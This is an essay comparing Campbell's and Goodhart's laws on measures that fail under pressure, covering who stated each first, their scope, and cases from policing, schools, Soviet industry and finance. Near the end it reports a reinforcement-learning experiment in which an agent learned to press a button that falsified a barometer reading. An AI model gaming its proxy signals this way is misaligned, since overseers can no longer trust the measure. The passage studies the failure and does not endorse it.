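# Campbell's law versus Goodhart's law: Jeffery Rodamar's argument about priority and scope

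## The two laws and Rodamar's claim about them

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, both from the 1970s, describe what goes wrong when people use a number to control the thing it measures. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wrote about social indicators, which are measures of a condition of society, such as a crime rate or an average test score. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote about statistical relationships that central banks hoped to use to control the money supply. Writers on metrics often treat the two laws as closely related or as the same idea, and many of them call it Goodhart's law.

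In "There ought to be a law! Campbell versus Goodhart", a one-page note in the statistics magazine *Significance* in November 2018, Jeffery Rodamar argued that Campbell's law probably came first, since versions of it go back to 1969. This account relies on works that cite or describe the note, not on the note itself. One of them, Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), lists Rodamar among its references and gives the order of discovery as "first Campbell, then Goodhart". Rodamar may also have held that Campbell's law is broader than Goodhart's, but the works that describe the note report only the claim about dates. The case for breadth therefore has to rest on what Campbell and Goodhart wrote.

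The law's name matters partly because it assigns credit and partly because people use it to find the original text. Someone who hears that falsified crime figures are "Goodhart's law in action" and looks up the original will find a paper about British bank deposits. The blogger alexwlchan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, describes often hearing Goodhart's law mentioned in the technology industry and quotes Cat Hicks's reaction: "I think most of the time we mean Campbell's law". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, suggest that people now interpret Goodhart's law so broadly that it may be "ambiguous what the term means".

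### Campbell's wording

Campbell (1916–1996) taught at Northwestern University from 1953 to 1979 and was president of the American Psychological Association in 1975. He specialized in research methods, particularly how to tell what caused a change when a laboratory experiment is impossible. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, which Campbell wrote with Julian Stanley in 1963, became a standard work for people who evaluate public programs. Campbell wanted governments to try out reforms as experiments and let the data guide what they did next. Such a government would rely heavily on its indicators, so anything that distorted them would threaten the whole plan.

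The usual source for Campbell's law is "Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change", a paper that Dartmouth College's Public Affairs Center issued in 1976 and a journal republished in 1979, though Campbell had written on the subject before. The law states that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." The first effect is called indicator corruption. People with a stake in the decision have a reason to alter the figure, or whatever feeds into it, and the figure no longer measures the condition accurately. The second effect is process corruption, in which the activity being measured, such as schooling or policing, itself gets worse.

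Campbell's example in the same paper was the school achievement test. Test scores can be a good guide to how much pupils have learned when teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. Once the scores become the goal, Campbell wrote, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status", and the teaching suffers as well. Suppose a class spends the spring drilling the question types from last year's test. Its average rises, which misleads anyone who reads it as a sign of general learning, and the drilling takes time from everything the test leaves out.

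Campbell's wording is fairly cautious. "Pressures" and "more apt" describe a risk that grows with use. He did not write that every indicator fails, or that one fails as soon as people start to use it.

### Goodhart and the British money figures

Goodhart was teaching monetary economics at the London School of Economics in 1968 when the Bank of England offered him a two-year secondment. He stayed until 1985. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that he was effectively the only person at the Bank who was reasonably expert in the latest monetary theory. The theory mattered because monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, wanted policymakers to give far more weight to the quantity of money, while the prevailing British view was that money had no dependable connection with spending.

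Much of the disagreement was about an equation, the demand-for-money function, which predicts how much money people and firms will want to hold, given interest rates and their incomes. A central bank can choose a growth rate for money and use the equation to find the interest rate that should produce it, but only if the equation is stable.

The Bank asked Goodhart to test this on British data, with Andrew Crockett's help. Their results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship for both a narrow definition of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which also included interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank came to prefer £M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions.

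The Bank soon put the finding to use. Britain had kept direct controls on the main banks' lending almost continuously since 1939. Bank officials thought the controls made banking inefficient and that lending was increasingly moving to channels they didn't cover. A stable equation meant the Bank could drop the controls and limit money growth with interest rates alone. The Treasury worried about an explosion of credit but eventually gave way, and the reform, called Competition and Credit Control, went ahead in 1971.

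In 1972 and 1973, bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, even though interest rates had reached 13% by the autumn of 1973. Goodhart's equation for £M3 broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

Critics blamed loose monetary policy. Goodhart agreed in retrospect that policy had been much too weak, but attributed much of the breakdown to the reform itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered deposits at interest rates close to those in the money markets. The Bank was relying on higher interest rates to make people hold less money, but much of what counted as money now paid the higher rates too. At one point, some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the proceeds, which raised the figures for both lending and money.

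The British equation for M1 kept working through 1973. In most developed countries the equations performed badly in these years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain why such equations did badly in general, but they do not obviously explain why the equations for the preferred indicators did worst.

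This is thin evidence for a law, and the British half is weaker than it looks. £M3, the measure the Bank chose, was also the one that included the interest-bearing deposits the reform had led banks to compete for. It might well have become unreliable even if nobody at the Bank had been watching it. The pattern across countries is better evidence, though in his recollections Goodhart offers it as an impression and gives no count of cases.

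### The sentence from Sydney

Goodhart stated the pattern as a law at a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. The conference volume contains two of his papers, "Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street" and "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which later writers could easily confuse. A footnote in the Reserve Bank's own bibliography identifies the second as the place where the law first appears. The Reserve Bank dates the printed volume to 1976, while a library catalog lists the paper as Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*. Most readers now find the text in a 1984 reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, whose abstract describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

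Goodhart's law is the claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". A statistical regularity is a relationship between at least two things, such as money and incomes. "Control purposes" means that somebody in authority is using one of those things to try to change the other, and "collapse" means that the relationship no longer holds.

In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the economist Steele (1999) uses wedding rings as an example. Ring sales in April probably predict the number of weddings in June. Suppose they also predict births a year or so later, and a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs that held while nobody was interfering with ring sales. Steele quotes Goodhart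 making the same point about economic data: once policy changes, there is no "guarantee of their exact continuation in the future". Nobody in the example cheats or falsifies anything, so it differs from the corruption that Campbell had in mind.

Goodhart named the law after himself as a joke. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a memoir by Goodhart that a central-banking blog reposted, describes the sentence as "a humorous, throwaway line" resting on "some limited empirical observation". He adds that others turned it into a serious part of social science. In the memoir he calls the line a "jocular footnote", but Radix UK's *Big data* recounts that he told an interviewer for a book it was "a throwaway line in a speech". In the memoir he also rewords the law to describe governments that rely on a regularity for control, and he drops the qualifier "tend to", writing instead that "that regularity will collapse".

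### The sentence most people quote

Goodhart did not write the commonly quoted version, which is different again: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

It took shape in two steps, both in British writing about accountability. Keith Hoskin's 1996 book chapter "The 'awful idea of accountability'" gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". This wording already changed the law a lot, replacing Goodhart's regularity with a measure and his pressure for control with a target. Hoskin presented the law as an inevitable result of holding people to account by numbers, and was not thinking about central banks.

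A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar form. In *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern (1997) discussed how the "audit explosion", the spread of procedures for checking performance, was affecting British universities. Her wording of the law is on page 308, according to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers. She followed it with an example from examinations: the more people expect a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree, the second-highest grade), the less anyone can learn from it about the individual student. Strathern credited Hoskin with calling this Goodhart's law, and mentioned that Goodhart's own observation had been about monetary control. Like Campbell's law, and unlike Goodhart's, her example describes a relationship of degree, in which more of one thing brings more of another.

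McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge academic, describes Strathern as having restated the law "more succinctly and more generally". That seems right, but the extra generality came from Hoskin and Strathern. Even the word "target" fits the original British episode only loosely. The Bank had a preferred indicator in 1973, and according to the memoir, Britain first published targets for money growth during the sterling crisis of 1976, the year after the Sydney conference.

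A later British episode fits Strathern's wording better. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, centered its economic strategy on a target for £M3, although Goodhart and others at the Bank warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was not reliable enough for this. In 1980 the government removed a remaining restraint on bank deposits, and £M3 jumped by nearly 5% in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. £M3 kept growing rapidly in the early 1980s without a matching surge in incomes. Goodhart noted that the old trend in the ratio of incomes to £M3 had broken "precisely in 1979". The government had also abolished exchange controls that year, so the target was not the only thing that had changed.

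Goodhart does not seem to mind the popular version. In the reposted account, he treats Strathern's sentence as a restatement of the same concept and explains the law through incentives. People affected by a target change their behavior to meet it, and the authorities may ignore this so that they can claim success. This explanation is much closer to Campbell's law than anything in Goodhart's 1975 sentence is. Goodhart's approval carries some weight in deciding what the name means today, but it doesn't change what the 1975 sentence claimed.

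### Priority and scope

Whether Campbell's law deserves the credit that Goodhart's name now gets is a question of both priority and scope. Priority means having stated an idea first, and who was first may depend on whether one counts talks, publications or named laws. Scope means the range of cases a law covers and the range of harms it predicts. An older law can be narrower, so evidence about dates doesn't show that Campbell's law covers more.

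The choice of wording matters to both priority and scope. Strathern's wording applies to any measure that anyone turns into a target, so comparing it with Campbell's sentence gives Goodhart credit for two decades of other people's rewriting. The fair comparison on priority is with Goodhart's original sentence from Sydney. Rodamar's claim has an obvious difficulty here, because the paper people usually cite for Campbell's law is from 1976, a year after Goodhart spoke. The claim therefore depends on what Campbell had said before then.

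## Which law was stated first

Campbell had been writing about the misuse of indicators for years before the 1976 paper. Showing that he was earlier than Goodhart, however, does not by itself show that people are wrong to call the idea Goodhart's law. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Campbell had stated the idea by a certain date.
2. Goodhart stated it after that, in 1975.
3. They stated the same idea.
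4. The person who states an idea first deserves the credit.

Readers can check the claims about when Campbell and Goodhart wrote against the dated texts. Whether the two had the same idea is a question of scope. Comparing the dates requires only that the laws overlap, which they do because both describe a number that becomes a worse guide once people in authority rely on it. The rule about credit also needs examining because it raises problems for Campbell as well as Goodhart.

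### Campbell in 1969

Campbell set out his plan for experimental reforms in *Reforms as Experiments*, published in *American Psychologist* in April 1969. He had already given versions of it as lectures at Northwestern in January 1968, at Oxford that September and in Prague that October.

Most of the article is about how officials misread their own results. In 1956, for example, the governor of Connecticut credited a crackdown on speeding with saving 40 lives, because road deaths had fallen from 324 to 284 in a year. Campbell pointed out that 1955 had been an exceptionally bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. A change in how people keep records can also look like a change in what they are recording, as it did in Chicago.

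When Orlando Wilson reorganized the Chicago police, recorded thefts of less than $50 rose steeply. Wilson had predicted the rise because his reform included better bookkeeping. Officers had been leaving many complaints out of the books, and Campbell noted that the old figures had suspiciously failed to rise as expected. Campbell normally advised officials to keep even a flawed recording system while testing a reform, so that they could compare figures from before and after. He thought Wilson couldn't do that, because resentful patrolmen would have started recording the missing complaints on purpose and "clobbered him with a crime wave". Recorded homicides hardly changed, which fits Campbell's remark that some measures are easier to distort than others.

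Chicago is a slightly awkward early example of Campbell's law, because the figures jumped when they became more accurate. The earlier figures were the corrupted ones, and Campbell did not explain why officers had ignored complaints. The patrolmen's threat is closer to the later law, because it would have worked only if the public was going to judge Wilson by the crime figures.

Campbell then generalized the point. He wrote that people who wanted to use official records as social indicators had to expect "politically motivated changes in record keeping that will follow upon their public use". He also warned that the approach would tend to "make the indicators themselves the goal of social action", and that legislators might change the indicator without addressing the problem. His example was a German divorce law of 1900, which changed the divorce rate but probably did not improve marriages.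 It also made the rate a worse measure of how many couples were unhappy or living apart.

By April 1969 Campbell had described indicator corruption and attributed it to public use of the figure. He had also warned about indicators becoming goals, an idea that most people now know from Strathern's wording. Process corruption is mostly missing. Campbell described officials who adjust a number or pursue it while neglecting the real problem, but he did not yet argue that the pressure makes policing or teaching itself worse. Nor did he claim that the damage grows with use. The article supports Rodamar's reported claim that *versions* of Campbell's law go back to 1969, but it does not support dating the whole law to that year.

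### The 1971 paper

Campbell returned to the subject in two talks in 1971, to the Eastern Psychological Association in April and the American Psychological Association in September. The paper behind the talks circulated widely but did not appear in print until 1988, in revised form. An evaluation journal later printed the original.

In that paper, *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, Campbell thought it likely that "indicators will change in validity once they become foci of social decisionmaking". Validity is how well a number measures what people take it to measure. This prediction is his closest early formulation of the law. It is also fairly close to Goodhart's, since in both, official use of a number changes what it means.

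The word "change" could mean improvement or decline, though. Campbell thought that officials whose records came under public scrutiny might keep them better, or might keep them "more defensively and biasedly". He suggested an experiment to test this. Researchers would visit half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago and copy their records. A year later, they would compare the quality of those records with that of records from the agencies no one had visited. By the time he wrote the law, he had decided that the change would be corruption.

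The paper's longest discussion of the problem concerns opinion surveys. A proposed program in Illinois would have asked welfare recipients to judge the services they received, and officials would have used the answers in setting budgets. Campbell supported the proposal but argued that the survey would be a kind of election and attract the same abuses. Elections have registration lists, secret ballots and poll watchers because people cheated or intimidated voters without them. A mailed survey would have few of these protections. If only a quarter of the recipients replied, an organized group could collect the unused forms and fill them in.

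Individual residents could distort the results too. If they knew that money would go to the neediest areas, they might exaggerate their complaints. They might also become less afraid of retaliation as they got used to the survey, so the results could show services getting worse while they were improving.

All of this is indicator corruption, and Campbell explains it in more detail here than he did in 1969. Process corruption is still hard to find. The Illinois plan would also have counted the units of service each agency delivered and used those counts in budgeting, and Campbell described this without objecting. In the 1976 paper, he cited research on an employment office where managers rated staff by the number of cases handled, and the staff responded with quick, ineffective interviews. He doesn't seem to have connected that kind of harm with the Illinois plan in 1971.

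### When Campbell wrote the law

Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, dated December 1976, states the full law and introduces it as a set of "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)". Campbell used the plural because he counted corruption of the indicator and corruption of the process as two laws. He reached them by treating indicators as similar to votes, and cited his 1971 work for the comparison.

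Campbell's first example was again from Chicago. Officials there protected the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people distrusted the vote count and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

Campbell's paper is dated December 1976, seventeen months after Goodhart's conference in Sydney, so by that date Goodhart was first. But Campbell almost certainly wrote the text earlier. According to a note on its first page, he presented a version at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. In his reference list, he also cites two papers from a seminar that Dartmouth and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, held in September 1974. He describes them as being in "this volume", which makes no sense in a paper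 issued on its own.

The phrase makes sense if Campbell wrote the text for the seminar's book. Dartmouth published that book, a collection of the seminar's papers, as *Social research and public policies* (Lyons, 1975), and the library record names Campbell as a contributor. Another clue is that the reference list dates one of Campbell's own forthcoming articles "probably 1975", which nobody would write in December 1976. Apart from a few obvious misprints, the list contains nothing dated later than 1975.

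Campbell's law was therefore probably in print in 1975, in a text that he finished in late 1974 or early 1975. He could have added the sentence stating the law for the 1976 version, but if he had revised the paper that much, he would probably also have corrected "this volume" and "probably 1975".

It is harder to say whether Campbell presented the law at Visegrád, because a "version" of a paper can differ a lot from the final text. In the 1976 text he still addresses "listeners" and apologizes for dwelling on American politics, which suits a talk in Hungary but would also suit an OECD seminar.

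### When Goodhart wrote his

The date of Goodhart's law is less certain than it looks. The Reserve Bank of Australia describes the conference volumes, dated 1976, as containing revised versions of seven papers from the July 1975 conference "and two additional papers". The bank lists nine papers, two of them by Goodhart, but does not say which two were additional. So Goodhart may have revised the paper containing the law after the conference, or he may never have presented it there.

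The best evidence that Goodhart used the sentence in Sydney is his reposted memoir, *Goodhart's law*, in which he recalls making the comment at the conference. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the July 1975 date depends on his recollection, while the printed evidence is from 1976.

The order of the two laws depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Campbell | Goodhart | Who was first |
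|---|---|---|---|
| The idea, at least in part | April 1969 | July 1975 | Campbell, by six years |
| The author's own sentence, in a talk | Possibly May or September 1974 | July 1975 | Probably Campbell, by about a year |
| The sentence in print | Probably 1975, certainly by December 1976 | 1976 | Probably Campbell |
| A law bearing the author's name | Not in the 1976 paper | 1975, by his own account | Goodhart |

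Campbell had the idea well before Goodhart, and this is well documented. His lead in writing the sentence that states the law is short, and the evidence for it has to be pieced together from a conference note, a reference list and a library record. Manheim and Garrabrant write that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and "arguably" seems about right.

Goodhart attached his own name to his law, even if he meant it as a joke, and by February 1985 an economics journal had published an article with "Goodhart's Law" in its title. Campbell stated his laws without naming them. That may be part of why Goodhart's name spread, but it has no bearing on who had the idea first.

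Careless citation can reverse the order. Many people know Campbell's paper, *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, from its journal publication, cited as Campbell (1979). Comparing that date with Goodhart's 1975 puts Goodhart four years ahead, while comparing it with the 1984 reprint of Goodhart's paper puts Campbell five years ahead. A fair comparison uses the dates of both talks or of both first printings.

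### Earlier writers

If the earliest statement deserves the credit, Campbell has a problem, because other people had published much of the idea before him. He was open about this. In the 1969 article he supported his warning about politically motivated record keeping with a citation to a 1967 work by Etzioni and Lehman, and in the 1976 paper Campbell cited several older works:

- David Granick in 1954 and Joseph Berliner in 1957 reviewed the harm that production targets did in Soviet industry.
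- V. F. Ridgway published an essay in 1956 on the "dysfunctional" effects of performance measures.
- Peter Blau studied government offices in a book that Campbell cited in its revised edition of 1963. In an employment office that rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.
- Jerome Skolnick's 1966 book on the police described the pressure to raise clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve.

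Skolnick's findings especially weaken Campbell's claim to priority. Police improved their clearance rate by not recording some complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. They also rewarded burglars who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, so confessing to more crimes could bring a lighter sentence. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. By Campbell's own account, these practices corrupted both the indicator and the justice system. Skolnick had therefore documented both halves of Campbell's law three years before "Reforms as Experiments".

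One possible defense of Campbell's priority is that these writers described particular cases, while he stated a general law. This works fairly well against Granick, Berliner, Blau and Skolnick, who studied specific institutions, but less well against Ridgway, who wrote about performance measures in general. Ridgway was also ahead of Campbell on the remedy. Campbell recommended using several imperfect indicators together in 1969, and in 1976 he still listed himself among those who expected this to help, but acknowledged that Ridgway doubted it.

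The defense also makes it harder for Campbell's supporters to claim both the early date and the complete law. If credit goes to the person who states a general law, and not to the person who first describes the problem, then the 1969 article counts for less, because Campbell generalized only part of the law there. His priority would then depend on the sentence that states the full law, where his lead over Goodhart is only probable and is about a year at most.

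### Ravetz, Lucas and the question of influence

Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science, also often comes up in this history. In his 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, he discussed how people can game a system when the goals of their work are too subtle to specify fully. The book came out after Campbell's 1969 article and before Goodhart's law, but Ravetz did not state a law about indicators.

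The American economist Robert Lucas is a closer rival to Goodhart. In a 1976 paper, Lucas argued that economists cannot safely use relationships from past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because people will change their behavior in response to it. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In the memoir *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart writes that his law contains the core of the critique but lacks its deeper analysis. He also considers his law "rather more general", because it covers the behavior of both the authorities and the people they are trying to control.

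Radix UK says Goodhart unknowingly "upstaged" Lucas. That is true only if one compares Goodhart's talk with Lucas's publication, since both men's papers appeared in print in 1976. Lucas is a stronger rival than Campbell for priority on Goodhart's original sentence, which was about statistical relationships that fail under a new policy.

There is no evidence that Campbell and Goodhart knew each other's work when they wrote their laws. Campbell's reference list does not include Goodhart, and if he finished the text before July 1975, he could not have cited the Sydney paper. The notes the publisher lists for Goodhart's paper cite studies of money and banking and do not mention Campbell. Goodhart's later memoir mentions Lucas, Hoskin and Strathern, but not Campbell.

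Campbell and Goodhart most likely developed their laws independently, though the lack of citations between them cannot prove it. Campbell spoke at Oxford in September 1968, the year the Bank of England recruited Goodhart, but his audience was the social psychology section of the British Psychological Society. He was working from crime records and school tests, while Goodhart was working from bank deposits.

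## Which law covers more

Campbell and Goodhart worked from such different material that their laws probably don't have exactly the same scope. A law can also apply to many cases while predicting few kinds of harm, or the reverse. Anyone who calls Campbell's law broader therefore needs to specify whether they mean that it applies to more cases or predicts more kinds of harm.

### Comparing the terms

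Campbell's law is about social indicators, while Goodhart's is about any observed statistical regularity, and its wording doesn't limit it to society. The laws overlap because a social indicator is useful only while it rises and falls with the condition it tracks, and that link is a statistical regularity. Test scores, for example, are informative as long as pupils who know more get higher scores. When a social indicator stops tracking its condition, a regularity has failed too. But many regularities involve no social indicator, such as the one between air pressure and the next day's weather.

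Campbell's law covers more of the uses that can make a measure fail. It applies when people use a number for any kind of social decision, whereas Goodhart's law applies when somebody tries to control one thing by acting on another. Suppose a state divides a fixed sum of money among its counties by population. Every county has a reason to overcount its residents, although the state isn't trying to change where people live. Campbell's law covers this case directly, but Goodhart's covers it only if "control purposes" can include sharing out money.

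Goodhart's sentence covers one failure, the collapse of the regularity. Campbell predicted that both the indicator and the process being measured would be corrupted, and he counted these as separate laws. Indicator corruption roughly matches Goodhart's collapse, since in both cases people lose a reliable guide. Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover process corruption. A central bank that can no longer trust its money equation may well make worse decisions, but that doesn't mean banking itself has deteriorated.

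Later writers have extended Goodhart's law to include harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from Strathern's 1997 wording and distinguish a weak law from a strong one. Under the weak law, pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, and under the strong law it damages the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on how likely the measure and the goal are to diverge very far. The strong law is close to process corruption, but because it refines Strathern's wording, it isn't evidence that Goodhart predicted such damage in 1975.

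The two laws also differ on whether failure is gradual. In Campbell's law, corruption increases with use, so a lightly used number may be slightly corrupt and still worth having. Goodhart's law describes a more abrupt failure, in which a regularity will "tend to" collapse once the pressure starts. That phrase makes the collapse less certain, but it doesn't imply that the collapse is gradual.

Campbell also claimed only that his laws held "at least for the U.S. scene". He expected methods of evaluation to work in most countries, but thought the political problems they faced would vary with the political system. A few pages after stating the laws, he cited similar trouble in Soviet industry and suggested that the problem might be universal. Goodhart likewise presented the British experience as an illustration of themes that might be relevant in several countries. These geographical qualifications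 do little to distinguish the two laws.

### Three ways to raise a clearance rate

Suppose a city's police record 1,000 burglaries in a year and solve 200, a clearance rate of 20%. The mayor demands 25%. If the number of burglaries stays the same, the police can reach the target in at least three ways:

| What the police do | Reported rate | Burglaries actually solved | Goodhart's law | Campbell's law |
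|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 50 more burglaries | 250 of 1,000 | 250 | No failure | No failure |
| Leave 200 unsolved complaints unrecorded | 200 of 800 | 200 | The regularity fails | Indicator corruption |
| Reward a burglar for falsely confessing to 50 | 250 of 1,000 | 200 | The regularity fails | Indicator and process corruption |

If the police solve 50 more burglaries, the target has worked, which is consistent with both laws. But policing as a whole could still get worse if the extra detectives came from the squad that investigates assaults. The burglary figure would be accurate, so the process would be corrupted but the indicator would not. Goodhart's law would apply only if the mayor had been treating the burglary rate as a guide to police work in general.

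Leaving complaints unrecorded corrupts both the clearance rate and the number of recorded burglaries, which falls by a fifth. Campbell noted that this kind of evasion is hard to catch because nobody else keeps a record of the complaints. He thought President Nixon's crackdown on crime had mainly affected the statistics, as police recorded fewer crimes and moved others into less serious categories. If nobody investigates the unrecorded complaints, the police are also doing their job worse, so Campbell's second law applies too.

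The false confession shows the difference between the laws most clearly. It closes 50 burglary cases while the actual culprits remain free, and the burglar who confessed gets a lighter sentence for claiming more crimes. Campbell thought plea bargaining was probably acceptable in most cases, and that the harm came from combining it with the clearance rate. Goodhart's law explains why the mayor should stop trusting the 25% figure, but it gives no reason to expect unjust sentences.

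### Campbell's other cases

Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". The example he considered clearest came from Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind. The contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. They taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that they had done what was agreed, which was to raise scores on that test.

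Both laws cover the Texarkana case. The link between scores and learning broke when the schools used scores to control the contractors, and the teaching got worse because the contractors partly taught answers to particular questions. In their defense, the contractors denied that there was any goal behind the measure. If the score really was the whole goal, nothing had failed and neither law would apply, since both concern numbers that stand for something else people want.

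Both laws fit Soviet industry equally well. Planners had several useful measures of a factory's output, including its value, its weight and the number of items, but each caused trouble when it became the official target. Factories that had to maximize value made a single product to avoid stopping to retool. A nail factory with a target for weight made its largest nails, and one with a target for the number of items made its smallest. Even if the reported tonnage was accurate, it was no longer a guide to useful production, as Goodhart's law predicts. The country had too much of some goods and too little of others, as Campbell's second law predicts.

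In Vietnam, early estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and, to Campbell, unbelievably large. The American military replaced them with a count of the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield, which it expected to be lower and easier to check. It then began to judge individual units by the count, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside, or instead of, gaining territory. Campbell blamed this pressure for Lieutenant Calley's part in the massacre of civilians at My Lai. That is a very large claim, and he offered no evidence about Calley's motives. Still, the example shows how much more Campbell's law can predict than Goodhart's, which would lead one to expect only that the body count would become a poor guide to the war.

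Of these cases, only Campbell's comparison of Chicago's votes with its census sets a heavily used number beside a lightly used one, so it is the most direct test of his claim that the more a number is used for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. It is a weak test, because votes and censuses differ in many other ways and Campbell compared how much people trusted the two counts, not how accurate they were. He mentioned that the trusted census missed many young Black men. The case also fits Goodhart's law poorly, because election officials don't use vote totals to control something that the totals previously predicted.

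Campbell thought the cost-of-living index was "relatively immune to distortion", although it already had a regular place in American political decisions. This observation counts against him, but it is still consistent with his first law, because the law predicts pressure on the number and a well-run agency may resist pressure. In that case, heavy use alone is a poor guide to which numbers have become corrupt.

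### Failures without cheating

Manheim separates the laws by what each man noticed. Campbell saw that participants exploited metrics, while Goodhart saw that conclusions about a system broke down when its rules changed. A regularity that fails without anyone exploiting it would fit Goodhart's observation but not Campbell's.

The German divorce law of 1900, which Campbell discussed in 1969, is one example. The divorce rate could become a worse guide to the state of marriages without anyone falsifying a record. If the legislators wanted to save marriages by controlling divorce, the case fits Goodhart's sentence well. It fits Campbell's later wording less well, because "corruption pressures" suggests people with a motive to tamper with the figure. In this respect, his 1969 examples were broader than the law he later wrote.

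Goodhart's money-demand equation also failed without anyone cheating. If some borrowers inflated the money figures by redepositing their loans, they did so for profit, not to influence the Bank of England.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into four kinds, only one of which requires an opponent. In their general setting, a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it, and favors whatever scores highly on the proxy.

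- **Regressional:** The proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. Suppose ability and luck are independent, follow bell curves and contribute equally to the variation in a test. Applicants who score 20 points above average will then be, on average, only 10 points above average in ability.
- **Extremal:** The relationship changes at extreme values. An instrument may give too low a reading in winds stronger than its designers planned for, so its readings stop predicting damage in the usual way just when the damage is greatest.
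- **Causal:** The regulator's own action changes the relationship. Someone who uses wind measurements to choose a site and then fills it with windmills will alter the wind.
- **Adversarial:** Other people, with goals of their own, exploit the regulator's choice of proxy.

The regressional kind is the hardest to count as Goodhart's law in its original sense. Luck affected the scores before anyone used them, and high scorers are still better than average, so the relationship weakens but doesn't collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match the original discussions. People can exploit this effect without falsifying anything. Campbell had heard rumors of remedial programs that admitted only the lowest scorers on a first test. Some of those pupils had scored low because of a bad day, so the group's average would rise on the next test even if the program taught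 them nothing.

Manheim and Garrabrant connect Campbell's law only with the adversarial kind, which is too narrow. They classify cases where the regulator offers a reward separately, as the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. Under that division, Texarkana would be a cobra effect and not an example of Campbell's law, although Campbell considered it an especially clear example.

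Processes can also be corrupted without an opponent. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) describes a model of science by Smaldino and McElreath in which researchers compete on how much they publish. Successful researchers pass their methods on to the next generation, and careless methods produce more papers, so rigor declines over time even though nobody in the model cheats or changes methods in response to incentives. Publication counts are a social indicator, careers depend on them, and science gets worse, so the model fits the second half of Campbell's law. In Braganza's own model, people also care about the shared goal, which can limit the decline.

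### A barometer and a button

An experiment in Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) falls outside Campbell's wording. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Ashton's program controlled a simulated dog in Scotland that had to decide whether to wear a coat for its walk. High air pressure led to sun in the next period 90% of the time, and low pressure led to rain just as often. The dog couldn't observe the pressure, only a barometer that was right 90% of the time.

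In each period the dog could go out with a coat, go out without one, wait, or press a button that set the barometer to high but had no effect on the weather. The dog earned 8 points for going out without a coat in the sun and 4 for wearing one in the rain. It lost 8 points for going out in the wrong clothes and 1 for waiting or pressing the button.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. A2C, which learns only from the strategy it is currently following, learned in every run to wait for a high reading and then go out without a coat. DQN, which learns from stored past experience, learned in every run to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat. DQN averaged 2.05 points, and A2C averaged 4.15.

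The rules of the simulation explain the gap. Going without a coat was worth about 5 points on average after a genuine high reading, when the chance of sun was 82%, but nothing on average after a button press, when the chance was 50%. When Ashton gave DQN the pressure itself, it never pressed the button. Ashton suspects that DQN's stored experience mixed genuine high readings with those the button had produced.

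This matches Goodhart's sentence almost exactly, because the barometer predicted the weather until the program used it for control. A2C's better result is consistent with the law, since the reading would have become just as useless if A2C had pressed the button. Campbell's law doesn't apply, because the barometer is not a social indicator and nobody had a reason to corrupt it. The experiment is a toy problem with two algorithms on default settings, so it can't show how common such failures are. But one clear case is enough to show that Goodhart's sentence covers systems that Campbell's doesn't.

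### What the extra breadth is worth

The word "any" gives Goodhart's sentence much of its breadth but also makes it too strong. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by relying on the heater's regular effect, and that regularity doesn't collapse. Steele reads the law more narrowly, as applying to relationships that depend heavily on the institutions of the time. His reading covers bank deposits and wedding rings but not the barometer. One could instead limit the law to relationships that the act of control disturbs, but that would make it nearly circular. Manheim and Garrabrant's categories are more informative because they specify how relationships fail.

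*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) reports that people have named similar failures in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology, but that it has been unclear whether one mechanism causes them or they only look alike. If they only look alike, Goodhart's law is broad partly because people apply one name to failures with different causes.

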